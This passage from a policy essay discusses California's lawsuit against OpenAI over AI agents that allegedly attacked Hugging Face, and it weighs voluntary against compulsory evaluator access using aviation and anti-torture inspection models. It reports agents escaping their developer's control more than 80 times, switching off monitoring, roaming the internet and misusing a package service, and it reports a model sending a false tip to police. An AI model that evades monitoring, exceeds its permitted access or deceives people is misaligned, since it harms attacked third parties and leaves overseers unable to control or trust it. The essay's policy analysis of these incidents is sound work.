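The Security Council responded in 2022 by exempting humanitarian work from the asset freezes in its sanctions, while keeping the sanctions. Both cases are warnings about badly designed compulsion, but they do not show that the ICRC would have better access if armed groups had no legal duties.

### California sues

California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI on 16 November 2026 over the attack on Hugging Face and other incidents. The suit is the first serious test of whether legal action makes a frontier developer less open. In his *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, Bonta alleges that OpenAI knowingly tested dangerous models without adequate safeguards and misled the public about its precautions. OpenAI spokesperson Drew Pusateri replied that the suit appeared to single out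 the company for a problem every major AI lab had identified. No court has ruled on the allegations.

Much of the state's evidence comes from OpenAI. The company told Bonta's office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. International Business Times UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* cautions that these are cases the company reported, not 80 confirmed cyberattacks. According to Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026), the complaint also draws on OpenAI's publications, including its October disclosure that internal agents could switch off monitoring and its research showing that more capable models are harder to supervise.

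METR's role is less clear. Bonta does not name it in the complaint's introduction. Clubic's *OpenAI aurait perdu le contrôle de ses agents IA* reports that the complaint's counts of agents on the message board and in the attack match those METR published in August. The state may have taken the counts from METR or from OpenAI, whose records METR had used. Either way, a prosecutor can now use an evaluator's public report to decide what to ask for.

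Other allegations concern less publicized warnings. According to Clubic, the state says that staff spotted an agent on the internet on 26 May, that a monitoring tool raised an alert on 27 June, and that the package service the agents were misusing failed on 4 July. It alleges that OpenAI resumed the tests three days later without closer monitoring. If that is right, the case rests on what the company did after it had reason to worry, and its later openness mainly made this easier to prove.

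Four non-profits had sued OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceX four days earlier. Their *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) cites incidents from news reports, including a false tip that an Anthropic model sent to the Philadelphia police. Anthropic had disclosed that incident itself. A cautious company lawyer could conclude from the two complaints that developers should publish less about their failures and promise less about their safeguards.

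The complaint also accuses OpenAI of stonewalling, in a passage that Johnson quotes at length in *California sues OpenAI over AI agents' summer hacking spree* (2026). Bonta announced his investigation and served a subpoena in September, according to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026). Clubic reports that OpenAI first answered with a 14-page letter and no documents, and later sent some public material and redacted correspondence. Pusateri denies that OpenAI stonewalled, and told Myrow that the company had briefed Bonta's office several times.

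METR and Redwood obtained much more by agreement in six days than the state did in the six weeks between its subpoena and its suit. But OpenAI admitted to Bonta's office about three times as many incidents of this kind as the 27 it had published, a total nobody outside the company had known. A voluntary investigation limited to one attack could hardly have produced that number.

The lawsuit is unresolved. Daniel Ho, a law professor at Stanford, told Myrow that a judge could order better monitoring, and that discovery, in which each side must hand over evidence, could produce a fuller account of what happened. The public might not see that account if the parties settle first. The state also wants OpenAI to give up any profits from the alleged misconduct and pay $2,500 per defendant for each violation. If a court counted each of the 80 losses of control once against each of the two OpenAI entities,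 the penalty would be $400,000. A different method, such as counting each customer misled, could make it far larger. For a company of OpenAI's size, an order to change how it tests models would probably matter more than the penalty.

Almost three weeks after the filing, there is no public sign that OpenAI has reduced any evaluator's access. It signed its agreements with Apollo and three other groups on the day the state sued, and Pusateri promised to keep working with Bonta's office. This is mildly reassuring. OpenAI had negotiated the agreements before the suit, but it already knew about the investigation when it signed them. A better test will come when the pilots end and OpenAI has to decide whether to renew them while its lawyers consider what each new report might add to the case.

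Fifteen other states have told OpenAI to preserve its records. Their demands also include protecting employees who report harm and halting the tests that led to the attack until OpenAI can show they are safe, according to the Pennsylvania Office of Attorney General's *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI*. The federal government lacks a step like these letters between voluntary access and compulsory powers.

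### Protecting the report but not the conduct

In July, before any of these lawsuits, METR asked AI companies to log their agents' misbehaviour systematically and let independent researchers investigate the worst cases, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*. A company that keeps such a log now knows that a prosecutor may demand it. In the payoff model, a fine for honest mistakes can likewise make even a careful developer refuse access.

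American aviation has dealt with this problem for 50 years. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) set up a scheme in 1975 for pilots to report near misses, but many did not want to confess to the agency that could take away their licences, so NASA took over the reports in 1976. NASA removes names before passing on the lessons, and the FAA agrees not to use the reports for punishment. A pilot who reports an inadvertent violation within ten days can also avoid a penalty, unless they have another recent violation. Neither protection covers crimes or accidents.

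Under similar rules for AI, OpenAI could have reported the Medicare breach to Australia within ten days of discovering it without risking a fine. The rules would not have protected it over the attack on Hugging Face, because the attack was far too serious and Hugging Face discovered it first. OpenAI would also struggle to call its conduct inadvertent if it had resumed the tests after several warnings, as the state alleges.

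The protection has to cover the report but leave the underlying records open to investigators. Otherwise a company could give its most damaging files to a friendly evaluator and claim no court could see them. Lawmakers would also have to decide whether the protection applies in private lawsuits. A promise from one regulator would not have stopped the four non-profits or another state's attorney general.

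NASA's role also shows the value of separating the people who learn about mistakes from those who punish them. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) keeps the same separation but has more power. It can enter a crash site and demand evidence, but it cannot fine an airline, and nobody can use its conclusions about an accident's cause in a lawsuit for damages. A similar body for AI could compel a developer to open its records after a serious incident without deciding who was to blame. RUSI found that developers are wary of the EU's AI Office because it is a regulator, which suggests that they would value this separation.

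Some proposals would bring the roles of evaluator and enforcer closer together. Florida's attorney general has asked a court to stop OpenAI from developing new models without safety guardrails approved by a third party, according to the National Law Review's *OpenAI Sued for AI Agent Hacks*. An evaluator with that power would no longer have to persuade anyone, but engineers would have good reason to be guarded with it, and the developer would have a strong interest in choosing a lenient one. It would be safer for evaluators to report what they find and for a public official to decide what to do. Evaluators would also need permission to warn the official about urgent dangers, because the official would not learn of them if the two roles were completely separate.

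A third design gives outsiders a legal right of entry but has them work confidentially and seek cooperation first. European states have agreed in advance to let the Council of Europe's anti-torture committee visit any place where they hold detainees, so the committee doesn't need permission for each visit. Like the ICRC, it keeps its reports confidential unless the state agrees to publish them. If the state won't cooperate or improve conditions, the committee can make a public statement, which it has done only about ten times in more than 30 years. A developer under a similar arrangement couldn't refuse entry, though it could still dispute the findings.

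Inspectors need to use a right of entry often enough to keep it usable. The Chemical Weapons Convention has let any member demand a surprise inspection of another since 1997, but no member has done so, partly because a demand would amount to a public accusation. The anti-torture committee avoids this by visiting every state regularly. An AI law could require a few visits a year, with some of the companies chosen at random, so that an inspection would not imply wrongdoing.

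### The case for no backstop

Some people have good reasons for wanting to leave access entirely voluntary. One is that threats can replace a sense of obligation with a calculation. Uri Gneezy and Aldo Rustichini tested this for *A Fine Is a Price* (2000) at ten Israeli nurseries, six of which started fining parents who collected their children late. Late collections roughly doubled at those six and did not fall again when the fine ended. Parents who had felt guilty about keeping a teacher waiting now seemed to think they were paying for the time. Short and Toffel similarly found that companies kept promises better when nobody had explicitly threatened them.

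The nurseries' fine was small, however, and a larger one might well have worked. A developer deciding whether to delay a product launch by two months also has far more at stake than a parent running late. The experiment is a good argument against petty penalties for late paperwork, but not against a power to stop a dangerous test.

A more serious worry is that governments might abuse a right to enter AI companies. One court has already found that the American government unlawfully punished Anthropic for criticising it. Officials could use the right of entry to look for trade secrets, political bias or leverage in a contract dispute. A developer that gives METR access can be fairly sure of METR's purpose. Anyone who distrusts the government in power may reasonably prefer weaker scrutiny by people who cannot abuse it.

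That preference is harder to defend because voluntary access has not kept the government out. Anthropic had an agreement with CAISI and let officials test its models, but it still received the export order in June. Bonta sued OpenAI without an AI law, using general laws on unfair business practices and public nuisance. Those laws contain no standard for testing AI agents, no protection for a company that reports its own failures and no rule about what an evaluator may keep confidential. Developers in California are therefore already subject to compulsory powers alongside their voluntary agreements, and they find out what those powers require after something has gone wrong.
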